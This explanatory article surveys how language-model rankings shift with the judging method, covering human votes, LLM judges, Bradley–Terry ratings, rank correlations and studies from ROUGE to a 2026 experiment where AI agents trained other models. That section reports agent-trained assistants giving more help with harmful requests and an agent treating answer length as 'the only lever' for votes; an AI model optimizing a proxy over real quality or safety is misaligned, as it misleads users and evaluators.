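# Why language-model rankings change with the judging method, and what that means for trusting benchmarks

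## How are language models scored, and what counts as a disagreement between two rankings?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a user's request, called a prompt. People choosing between models usually start from a ranking. Most rankings come from a benchmark, which is a set of prompts and a method for scoring the models' answers. If a prompt has one correct answer, a program can check the models' answers against a key. Other prompts, such as a request for a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer, so a person, or a second language model standing in for one, has to judge what the models write.

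*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides an automatic ranking into four parts: the prompts, the model that evaluates the answers, the type of question put to that model, and the calculation that turns its replies into a ranking. The last three make up the judging method, and a human voter can replace the evaluating model. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by whether the questions are a fixed set or arrive live from users, and by whether answers are scored against a known answer or by preference. If two leaderboards differ in both respects and order the models differently, readers can't tell from the rankings alone whether the questions or the judging caused the difference.

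### One question, two answers, four judging methods

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows how much scores can depend on the judging method. The prompt is a multiple-choice question about what happens if the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market, with an instruction to output only the answer. One model replies with option (A), "the money supply will increase". The other replies, "The Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market to increase the money supply." Both replies get the same economics across, but only the first follows the instruction.

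A human vote is the simplest way to choose between two answers. On Arena, the public website earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the voting interface of 2023 and 2024, which had four buttons: one for each answer, one for a tie, and one to reject both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, and under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. The only marking criterion in Arena's *How It Works* is to choose the answer that best fits the voter's needs. A visitor in a hurry might pick a bare answer, and one who likes full sentences might pick a longer one, but the vote doesn't record the reason. Chiang and colleagues preferred pairwise votes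 to scores because a large crowd of strangers has no common grading standard.

An LLM judge can answer the same pairwise question. The judge model receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction to name the better one or declare a tie. Its verdict may depend on which answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ask twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie unless the same answer wins both times. Assigning the positions at random uses fewer queries and lets the effect average out over many prompts.

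The LLM judge can also give a pointwise score, marking each answer without seeing the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, includes a template in which the judge writes some reasoning and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". The pairwise template next to it lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth of explanation. Switching templates would therefore change the criteria as well as the form of the question. On the bond question, clarity could favour the bare option while depth favoured the sentence. Both answers might also receive an 8 where a direct comparison would have separated them. Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scores to miss such differences, and to shift more than pairwise verdicts when someone replaces the judge model.

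However, pointwise scoring takes fewer judgements than pairwise comparison. With m prompts and n models, it takes mn judgements, while comparing every pair in both orders takes mn(n − 1). For 20 models and 500 prompts, that is 10,000 judgements against 190,000. Many benchmarks reduce the number of comparisons by comparing each model with a single fixed opponent.

An automatic metric needs no new judgement. Exact match compares the reply with the stored key, "(A) the money supply will increase", so the bare option scores 1 and the sentence scores 0, although a reader would call both correct. A metric based on word overlap gives partial credit. The key has five words without its letter, and four of them occur in the sentence, so the sentence scores 4/5 if the metric measures how much of the key the answer covers. It scores only 4/14 if the metric measures how much of the answer comes from the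 key, because the sentence has fourteen words. Neither version works well for the follow-up question in the same exchange, which asks for three examples of how the bond purchases affect daily life, because thousands of good replies would share few words with any one reference.

When a prompt asks for a program, the response can be scored by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built a benchmark called HumanEval from 164 hand-written programming problems, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparing text with a reference solution because a problem has a vast number of correct programs, and the reference is only one of them. One of their example problems asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list.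 A solution written as a long loop may share little text with the reference and still pass every test, while a copy of the reference with the plus sign changed to a minus fails despite being almost identical.

Even a pass-or-fail test leaves a choice about what to report. Models usually write a different program each time, so Chen and colleagues use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. They draw n attempts, count the c that pass, and compute

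pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. They then average over the problems. If 3 of 10 attempts at a problem pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The two figures describe the same ten programs.

### From votes to ratings

Scores are easy to combine: take the mean or the median over all prompts and sort the models. Votes take more work. A model's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, depends on whom it met, and a mediocre model that has faced only weak opponents will look strong. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one number and predicts every contest from the difference between two numbers. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, then on the scale that chess players use

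P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A's probability of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. A 100-point gap looks large on a leaderboard, but the lower-rated model still wins more than one comparison in three.

The formula uses only the difference between two models' ratings. Adding 300 points to every model would not change any prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The 400 is also a convention. Chiang and colleagues write the same relationship with the natural exponential, and multiplying their coefficients by about 174 converts them to chess-style points.

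The ratings are the set of numbers that makes all the recorded votes, taken together, most probable. A tie can count as half a win for each model. The ratings can also be used to predict results for pairs that were never compared. If A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with B, and B wins 64 of 100 with C, the fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 above C, and so predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. This prediction assumes that one number per model is enough, which is false when preferences run in a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. LMArena's published leaderboard code fits ratings this way and includes an extension for style control, which estimates ratings as if the compared answers had the same length and formatting.

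People often call such numbers Elo ratings, after the chess system that uses the same formula. Elo's way of arriving at the ratings is different, though. It goes through the games one at a time, and Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, give the rule as

new rating = old rating + k × (result − predicted result),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k sets how far a single game can move a rating. Let A and B both start at 1,000 with k at 32, and let each win once. If A wins first, A climbs to 1,016 and B drops to 984. B's win now counts as a mild upset and earns slightly more than 16 points, so B finishes ahead, at about 1,001.5 to 998.5. Had B won first, A would have finished ahead by the same margin. A joint Bradley–Terry fit puts them level in both cases, because it takes no account of the order in which the votes arrived.

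The sequential rule makes sense for chess because players improve, so their recent games are more informative. Arena began with Elo but later dropped it. In a blog post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), its operators explained that most models stay fixed and the site has the full record of votes, so it doesn't need to update ratings game by game. They added that companies can change a hosted model without notice, so they try to pin particular versions. The ratings column in the post was still labeled Elo.

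### How far apart are two rankings?

Two rankings disagree about a pair of models when they put the pair in opposite orders. To sum up the disagreement over a whole list, researchers use a rank correlation, a number that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Take five models and two judging methods:

| Model | Rank by one method | Rank by the other | Difference | Difference squared |
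|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's ρ is calculated from the squared differences in rank, which add up to 4 here. With n models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's τ is calculated from pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs, and the two methods agree on eight of them and disagree on two (V with W, and Y with Z), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, a ρ from one study is not directly comparable with a τ from another. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because, without ties, the share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2, or 20% here.

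Both figures are fairly high even though the leader has changed. A rank correlation gives every position the same weight. Swapping only V and W yields ρ = 0.9 and τ = 0.8, and so does swapping only Y and Z, though a buyer who wants the best model would care only about the first swap. The effect of a swap also depends on the length of the list. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers τ by 0.2 among five models but by about 0.01 among twenty, so two rankings of a long list that runs from very weak models to very strong ones can show a high correlation even when they disagree about the top few places. To focus on models that are close in quality, Gao and colleagues define a version of τ that counts only pairs whose human ratings lie within a chosen distance of each other. They also drop pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlap, because the human votes do not clearly separate those models.

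### Disagreement about answers and disagreement about models

A ranking of models rests on thousands of verdicts about answers, and two judging methods can be compared by their verdicts or by the rankings they produce. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, call these the verdict level and the system level, while Gao and colleagues call them instance and system. The common measure at the verdict level is Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Good agreement at one level does not guarantee good agreement at the other.

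Suppose human voters prefer A to B on 60 prompts out of 100. An LLM judge also prefers A on 60, but its choice on each prompt is independent of theirs. They agree on about 52 prompts, as expected by chance, so κ is about zero. Both methods still put A ahead by the same margin. Now suppose the humans prefer A on 51 prompts, and the judge makes the same choices except on three prompts, where it picks B instead of A. Agreement is 97% and κ is about 0.94, yet the judge puts B ahead by 52 to 48.

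The two cases differ in the direction of the disagreements. Errors in both directions cancel as verdicts accumulate, but errors that favour one model do not, so collecting more verdicts makes the wrong order look more certain. When the models are close, a small bias is enough to reverse their order. If the humans had preferred A on 80 prompts, the judge would have needed to switch more than 30 of them to do so.

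According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a faulty judge still ranks models in the right order if answers have only two possible grades and the judge treats every model the same way. Suppose a judge passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model that is right 70% of the time gets a pass rate of 65%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 60%. The gap is halved, but the order is still correct. If the judge instead passes half of the weaker model's wrong answers, that model's pass rate rises to 68% and it ranks first.

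With three or more grades, treating all models equally no longer guarantees the correct ranking. Suppose the grades are 0, 1 and 2, and a judge mistakes every 1 for a 2. A model whose answers all deserve a 1 then averages 2.0 instead of 1.0. A model that deserves a 2 on 60% of prompts and a 0 on the rest still averages 1.2, so it falls behind the first model when it should be ahead.

### Order and level

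Chen, Zheng and Zhu use a simple model of an Arena voter to separate the question of which language model is better from the question of how good each one is. The voter perceives some quality in each answer and has a threshold for what is acceptable. If neither answer reaches the threshold, the vote is "both are bad"; otherwise the better answer wins. If two answers have qualities of 6 and 4, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the 6, while a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both answers, even though the two voters would put them in the same order.

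Bradley–Terry ratings show the order of models and the relative distances between them, but not their absolute level. A rating of 1,400 is meaningful only in comparison with the other models' ratings, and if every model improved equally, the ratings would not change. Unit tests do measure a level, the share of a given set of problems solved, but that share depends on how hard the problems are. A pointwise score gives a level on the judge's own scale. If one judge always scores two points higher than another, they disagree about every model's level but rank the models in the same order.

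### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what it is supposed to measure. A program that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues note that for LLM judges, "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Researchers therefore check the two separately. Han and Kim repeat some comparisons with each judge to see whether the verdict recurs, and separately compute agreement with human votes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tracks how often a judge's verdict flips when the answers change places, apart from the judge's κ on each benchmark. Low reliability limits agreement between methods even when both measure the same thing, since a judge that reverses a fifth of its verdicts on a second run cannot fully agree with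 another method on both runs. Validity always depends on the particular claim. Arena votes may be a valid measure of which answers visitors like but a poor measure of whether the answer about the bonds is true.

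## Do human votes and automatic scores put models in the same order?

Since 2020, researchers have published several studies that rank the same models by human judgments and by automatic scores. The rank correlations between the two orders range from −0.90 to 0.95, and much of that spread comes from which models the researchers included.

### Word overlap and readers' choices

The earliest evidence comes from summarization. For years researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures a summary's word overlap with a reference summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) compared ROUGE scores with human choices between pairs of summaries. They trained one set of models to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They trained a second set further on people's choices. A separate reward model learned to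 predict which of two summaries a person would prefer, and the summarizer learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

When both summaries came from the imitating models, people preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from the models trained on human choices, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a sample of comparisons, so even 57% was well below human agreement. The reward model still matched people's choices 62% of the time on the better summaries, so it was still possible to tell them apart.

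ROUGE also ranked the models differently than people did. People preferred a small feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained by imitation. Yet on Reddit posts, the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation-trained ones. When Stiennon and colleagues let the models choose their words more randomly, the feedback-trained models scored higher. The feedback-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which accounts for some of the human preference. After an adjustment for length, people still preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time.

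Part of the trouble was that some reference summaries were flawed, and a summary can lose ROUGE points by being better than a flawed reference. On news articles, people rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 on average and the article's first three sentences 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer, but adjusting for length only lowered their score to 5.68. The team then read 20 cases in which the reference had scored much lower. In 13 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

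*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) reports a much larger conflict. The study compared three systems. BRIO was trained further on pairs of articles and summaries. T0 was trained on data for many tasks, including the same summary collections. The third system, a version of GPT-3, was only told to summarize the article in a given number of sentences. For each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, three crowd workers read all three summaries and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The automatic scores came from summaries of 500 older articles from each standard test collection.

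| News source | System | Best, by majority | Worst, by majority | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.71 | 3.8 | .858 |
| CNN | BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.44 | 6.6 | .864 |
| CNN | T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.46 | 5.9 | .859 |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 57% | 15% | 20.60 | 2.2 | .869 |
| BBC | T0 | 30% | 29% | 35.84 | 8.0 | .896 |
| BBC | BRIO | 20% | 56% | 41.04 | 10.6 | .901 |

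ROUGE-L and BLEU measure shared word sequences, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. All three rank GPT-3 last on both CNN and BBC articles. On the BBC articles, their ranking is the exact reverse of the human one, so Kendall's τ is −1. On CNN, they match the human ranking only in placing BRIO above T0, so τ is −0.33. Earlier researchers had treated a lead of 5 ROUGE points as large enough to trust. BRIO led GPT-3 by about 7 points on CNN and 20 on the BBC articles, but readers preferred GPT-3 both times.

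Results on a fourth collection, Newsroom, suggest why. T0 had trained on the other collections but not on Newsroom, and Newsroom was the only one where it scored below GPT-3. The metrics seem to give higher scores to systems that have learned the house style of the references. Dropping the references did not solve the problem. SUPERT and BLANC, which use only the article, reproduced the human order for the BBC style but put BRIO first on CNN.

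The human evaluation has weaknesses too. All three workers chose GPT-3 as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. GPT-3 also wrote longer sentences, averaging 23 words on CNN against BRIO's 16, and readers may have preferred the extra detail. The human votes and automatic scores covered different articles, although Goyal and colleagues saw no difference in GPT-3's quality on the older ones. These weaknesses don't look large enough to completely reverse the ranking.

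### Four Llama models and 160 benchmarks

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for agreement. It covers the four chat models of Meta's Llama 2 family, which have 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the usual measure of its size). Each model had scores on 160 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, reading and code. Paid annotators also compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5, on a scale from 1 (Llama much better) to 7 (GPT-3.5 much better). At least three people judged each of the 11,291 single-turn comparisons and 2,081 longer conversations.

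Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human scores. The best predictors included sections of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, a common-sense test. But on safety, and on prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, people rated the Llama answers lower as benchmark scores rose. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad behaviour, or that the safety benchmarks may be poor. Human scores for help with language and open question answering had no clear relationship with most benchmarks, even though some benchmarks consist of open questions.

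Thousands of comparisons make each model's human score fairly precise, but every correlation uses only four models. Two unrelated rankings of four models match perfectly one time in 24. The study correlates 55 human categories with 160 benchmarks, which gives 8,800 correlations, and about 370 of them would be perfect by chance if the rankings were unrelated. With four models, ρ can also take only a few values, and swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

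A bigger problem is that the four models differ mainly in size. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, and people tend to prefer their answers. Any two measures that rise with size will correlate across these models, even if they have nothing else in common. Parameter count itself would have ρ = 1 with any score that rises at each step in size, but it can't distinguish between two 70-billion-parameter models from different companies.

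Two further results of the study have the same weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, but four models cannot produce more than three, because once the scores are measured from their average, any three of them determine the fourth. The team also predicted each model's human scores from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but they may reflect little more than scores rising with model size, and the team warns against relying on them. The study does support the claim that benchmarks and people can both detect a tenfold increase in size within one family.

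### Wide fields and narrow ones

Other comparisons used more varied models and also found high correlations. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with human arena rankings at above 0.80, and benchmarks originally written in Basque correlated especially strongly. On average, Spanish benchmarks did not correlate with the same votes, because models that had improved in Basque had become worse in other languages. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) reports ρ = 0.85 between school-exam scores and human ratings for models ranging from the small Gemma 2 9B to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), a simple average of task scores correlated with Arena ratings at about 0.86, though a narrow subset of the tasks accounted for most of that correlation.

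Agreement with human votes was much less consistent in *DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied research agents, models that search the web in many steps and write a report. The paper compared seven automatic benchmarks with human votes on Search Arena, the Arena leaderboard for models with web access. The correlations ran from 0.94 for the paper's own tournament, run by an LLM judge, through 0.76 and 0.20, down to −0.90. Each rests on four to six models. The votes gave one model a clear lead, at 1,201 points, but the other five all lay between 1,125 and 1,142. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 17-point lead means winning 52% of comparisons, so a benchmark could rank those five in any order and hardly contradict the voters. But reversing those five while keeping the leader first lowers the correlation only to −0.14, so the benchmark that scored −0.90 must also have put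 the voters' clear favourite at or near the bottom.

Statisticians call the underlying effect range restriction: two measures correlate less when the things they measure are more alike. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each judging method's score for a model is the model's general ability plus a deviation of the method's own, which covers both what only that method rewards and plain noise. If ability varies across models with standard deviation s, and the deviations are independent with standard deviation d for both methods, then

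correlation = s² / (s² + d²).

If d is 50 rating points, the correlation is 10,000/12,500, or 0.80, in a mixed field with s = 100. Among close rivals with s = 25, it falls to 625/3,125, or 0.20. Neither method has become worse, but the same deviations that were small compared with the gaps between weak and strong models are larger than the gaps between close rivals.

The correlation can turn negative if a model's deviations on the two measures tend to have opposite signs, for instance because training time spent on one skill comes at the expense of another. If the deviations correlated at −0.5, the overall correlation would still be 0.70 in the mixed field, but −0.20 among the close rivals. *BenchScope* (2026) includes an example with two benchmarks instead of a benchmark and votes. Scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlate at about +0.5 across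 models that range widely in size, but at about −0.68 among open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters.

Other papers describe similar drops. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (2023) compared ROUGE-L with two other text metrics and found that they agreed less on tasks where the models performed about equally well. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes the same effect for single answers. The ratings from its three LLM judges and three human raters correlate at 0.78 overall, but the correlation must fall within any one band of scores, even if the ratings are nearly identical.

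Range restriction makes a published correlation hard to interpret without the list of models used to calculate it. A benchmark's developers can raise the figure by adding a few very weak models, without changing any questions. Range restriction also means that a low correlation doesn't prove a method is bad. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having an LLM judge compare each with one fixed opponent, the anchor. Across different anchors, Kendall's τ with Arena's human ranking averaged 0.48, which puts about 26% of model pairs in opposite order. The average was 0.90 against a ranking in which the judge compared every pair of models. The judge's ranking therefore depended only a little on the anchor, but it differed noticeably from the voters' ranking. We can't tell from τ alone how much of that difference reflects judgement and how much reflects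 strong models bunched together.

### Ten models from one base

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the size problem by comparing models of the same size built from the same starting point. The comparison was part of an experiment on whether AI agents can train other models. RSI Arena is separate from Arena but copies its voting method. Ten frontier models each received the same unfinished NVIDIA model, with about 30 billion parameters, and had up to six days and 1,000 GPU-hours to turn it into a useful assistant. The ten resulting assistants differed only in their later training and in settings such as their built-in instructions.

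The team then ranked the assistants in two ways. On the automatic side were 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. To summarize them, Huang and colleagues measured how far each assistant had moved from the unfinished model towards NVIDIA's own finished version, called NVIDIA Instruct:

progress = 100 × (assistant − unfinished model) / (NVIDIA Instruct − unfinished model),

where each term is a benchmark score. An assistant's overall progress is its median over the 12 capability benchmarks on which NVIDIA Instruct led by more than 10 points.

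People voted over four days, online and at COLM, a research conference on language models, so many of the voters probably knew the field well. Of the 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had time to read both answers. The ratings use the 795 valid votes from conversations without web search. The table lists the results in order of the plain rating.

| Assistant trained by | Progress | WildBench | AIME 2026 | Rating | Rating with style control |
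|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | −7.4 | 20.0 | 1,161 | 1,095 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | −13.7 | 6.7 | 1,064 | 1,024 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | −13.4 | 11.2 | 1,043 | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | −16.3 | 0.0 | 992 | 1,025 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | −14.9 | 6.7 | 983 | 1,002 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | −17.5 | 10.4 | 967 | 981 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | −26.9 | 0.0 | 962 | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | −24.5 | 0.0 | 936 | 934 |
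| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | −28.7 | 66.7 | 913 | 938 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | −27.2 | 10.0 | 796 | 887 |

Progress and the human rating correlate at ρ = 0.73. With ten models, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than about 0.65 in either direction, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

Individual benchmarks varied widely in how well their rankings correlated with the human votes. WildBench, in which an LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, had a correlation of 0.95, and four swaps of neighbouring models would turn its order into the voters'. Arena-Hard, in which an LLM judge compares each answer with a fixed opponent's, had a correlation of 0.85. The figure was 0.82 for SciCode, which runs scientific code against tests, and 0.77 for the science exam GPQA. The two mathematics competitions had the lowest correlations, 0.10 for AIME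 and −0.30 for HMMT, both too close to zero to distinguish from no relationship.

The published scores don't support a general rule that LLM judges agree with people and answer keys do not. MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, also uses an LLM judge, which checks each reply against a specific requirement, but its scores have a correlation of only about 0.08 with the human ratings. The ten assistants all scored between 13.0 and 17.0 on it, and this narrow range may partly explain the low correlation. WildBench's questions also gave it an advantage, because its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and RSI Arena's visitors could draw their questions from a bank built mostly from the same collection.

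### The best mathematician came eighth

The assistant that Muse Spark 1.3 trained solved two-thirds of the AIME problems, three times as many as NVIDIA Instruct, but it ranked eighth of ten in the human ratings with style control and ninth without it. Muse had trained the assistant on long worked solutions, which taught it to reason at length before answering. This suited AIME because the benchmark allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of one). Its correct answers used a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning.

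RSI Arena gave the same assistant a much tighter limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, too few for the typical correct AIME solution, and hid its reasoning from voters. In 8.6% of its answers, the assistant used up the limit on reasoning and the site had to ask it for a final answer. Voters often saw short or forced answers, so this disagreement comes partly from the conditions under which the assistant answered rather than from how its answers were judged.

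AIME was also too hard to measure the other nine assistants well. Three solved none of the 30 problems, and the best solved six. Without the Muse-trained assistant, the correlation with votes rises from 0.10 to about 0.45, which is still too low to rule out chance with only nine models. The 0.10 is weak evidence about whether people value mathematical ability, because most of these models had so little of it.

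Answer format distorted other scores. GPQA requires a last line reading "Answer: X", and the assistant that Step 5 Preview trained left it out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. It scored 2.3%, while random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The GLM-trained assistant omitted a required prefix from 400 of 485 answers on a long-context test and scored 2.6, although voters ranked it second. Such scores show whether a model follows the required format but are almost useless for judging its knowledge.

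The longer answer won 72% of the decisive human votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Assistants' ratings correlated slightly more strongly with their median answer length (0.78) than with their benchmark progress. The DeepSeek-trained assistant, which had the lowest rating, gave answers of under 150 characters about a fifth of the time.

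Adjusting the ratings for length and formatting (style control) narrowed the gap between first and last from 365 points to 208. It raised the DeepSeek-trained assistant by 91 points and lowered the Astra-trained one by 66. NVIDIA Instruct, included as a reference, had led the Astra-trained assistant by 21 points but now tied with it. The correlation between the ratings and benchmark progress barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72, so length and formatting do not account for the overall disagreement with the benchmarks.

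Huang and colleagues conclude that the two evaluations measure different things. Most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format, while voters judge whole answers to their own questions and prefer them complete and detailed. Longer reasoning followed by a brief answer can therefore raise benchmark scores but lose votes. This explanation fits the Muse-trained assistant well. It fits SciCode less well, because SciCode is a narrow coding test with a fixed pass mark, yet it ranked the assistants in nearly the same order as the voters did.

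### After training on votes

In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant, along with the two answers compared in each vote, and had three more days to improve it. New visitors then voted on the ten revised assistants, and the team ran the benchmarks again. NVIDIA Instruct had not changed, so its rating served as a common reference between the two rounds.

Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in the style-controlled ratings. Their rating changes had no clear relationship with their changes in benchmark progress (ρ = −0.19). The DeepSeek-trained assistant gained 172 rating points but only 4 points of progress, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. The MiniMax-trained one gained 68 rating points and lost 18 points of progress. Much of that loss again came from formatting, as 1,435 of its GPQA answers lacked the required last line,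 up from 80. The Step-trained assistant gained 98 rating points with answers of about the same length as before, although one agent had concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever".

The correlation of −0.19 is weak evidence that improving one measure doesn't affect the other. Eight of the ten assistants made 4 points of progress or less on the benchmarks, so there was almost no change to correlate. With only ten assistants, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.7 to 0.5.

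The correlation between progress and style-controlled ratings also fell, from 0.72 to 0.30. Training on votes may have weakened it by teaching agents what voters liked. But the style-controlled gap between the first and last assistants also shrank, from 208 points to 132, and that narrower range alone would lower the correlation. Huang and colleagues add that they can't isolate the effect of the feedback, because there were also extra days of training and a new set of voters. WildBench scores still correlated with the votes at 0.79.

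The safety results resemble those of the Llama study. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the assistants trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse gave more useful help with harmful requests after the first stage than the unfinished model did. The Grok-trained assistant still ranked second of the ten with style control applied. In the second stage, the MiniMax-trained assistant rose in the ratings while its score for harmful help increased from 2.6 to 24.5. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and probably few visitors tested it.

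### What follows for reading a leaderboard

Together these studies support using either human votes or automatic scores to separate models that differ widely in ability. In human votes and on most benchmarks, a much larger model usually ranks above a smaller one from the same family, and a leading commercial model usually ranks above a small open one. But when models are only a few places apart on a leaderboard, there is no good reason to expect the two rankings to agree, even if a study found a high correlation across a wider range of models.

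A correlation can go out of date even if it was measured in the right field. ROUGE was a usable guide while summarizers learned by imitating references, but it stopped being one when developers began to train them differently. A benchmark that matches votes today has been checked only against today's models, and developers who train for votes or benchmark scores change how the two are related.

The studies give much weaker evidence about why the rankings differ. Stiennon and colleagues applied ROUGE and human judgement to the same summaries, so the disagreement between the two must come from the judging. Goyal and colleagues used different articles for the human and automatic evaluations. In RSI Arena, the benchmarks and the voters differed in the questions, the length allowed, the format required and who judged. The gap between 0.95 for WildBench and 0.10 for AIME combines the effects of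 all these differences, and separating them takes experiments that hold the answers fixed and change only the judging method.

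## Does the same judge contradict itself when asked to choose instead of to score?

If a judge gives one answer a 6 and another a 5 in pointwise scoring, its scores imply that it prefers the first. If it picks the second in a direct comparison, it has contradicted itself. To find out how often this happens, researchers have the same judge both score the same answers and choose between them.

### Ratings and choices of the same answers

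In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) were the first to systematically compare scoring answers with choosing between them. Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs of them. Crowd workers did the same for 500 of the pairs. The team converted each pair of ratings into a preference, or a tie if the ratings were equal, and compared it with the direct choice.

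The two forms disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for the humans and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures, but its tables are clear.) That count includes every pair on which one form gave a tie and the other a winner. Adding up the cells of the tables separates those cases from true reversals:

| Outcome | Humans | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both forms named the same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
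| Both forms gave a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Ratings tied, choice named a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Choice tied, ratings named a winner | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The forms named opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

About three-quarters of the human disagreements, and 85% of GPT-3.5's, involve a tie. But when scoring and choosing both produced a winner, they picked opposite winners 34% of the time for the humans and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Cohen's κ is about 0.11 for the humans and 0.06 for GPT-3.5.

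Thirteen workers gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices, so the human figure does not show people contradicting themselves. In a separate check, Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, agreement between the ratings and the choices is about 63%, so much of the human disagreement may be disagreement between people.

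GPT-3.5 is a cleaner test, since the same model answered both questions at the setting with the least random variation. The prompt for choices offered only two options, and the team recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its pick when the answers were swapped, which happened on 47.1% of pairs. A tie therefore did not mean that GPT-3.5 had judged the two answers equally good. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and choices still disagreed on 50% of pairs. All the answers came from one model, so many pairs were close in quality, and the contradictions were concentrated in pairs with similar ratings.

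### A lead that depends on the question

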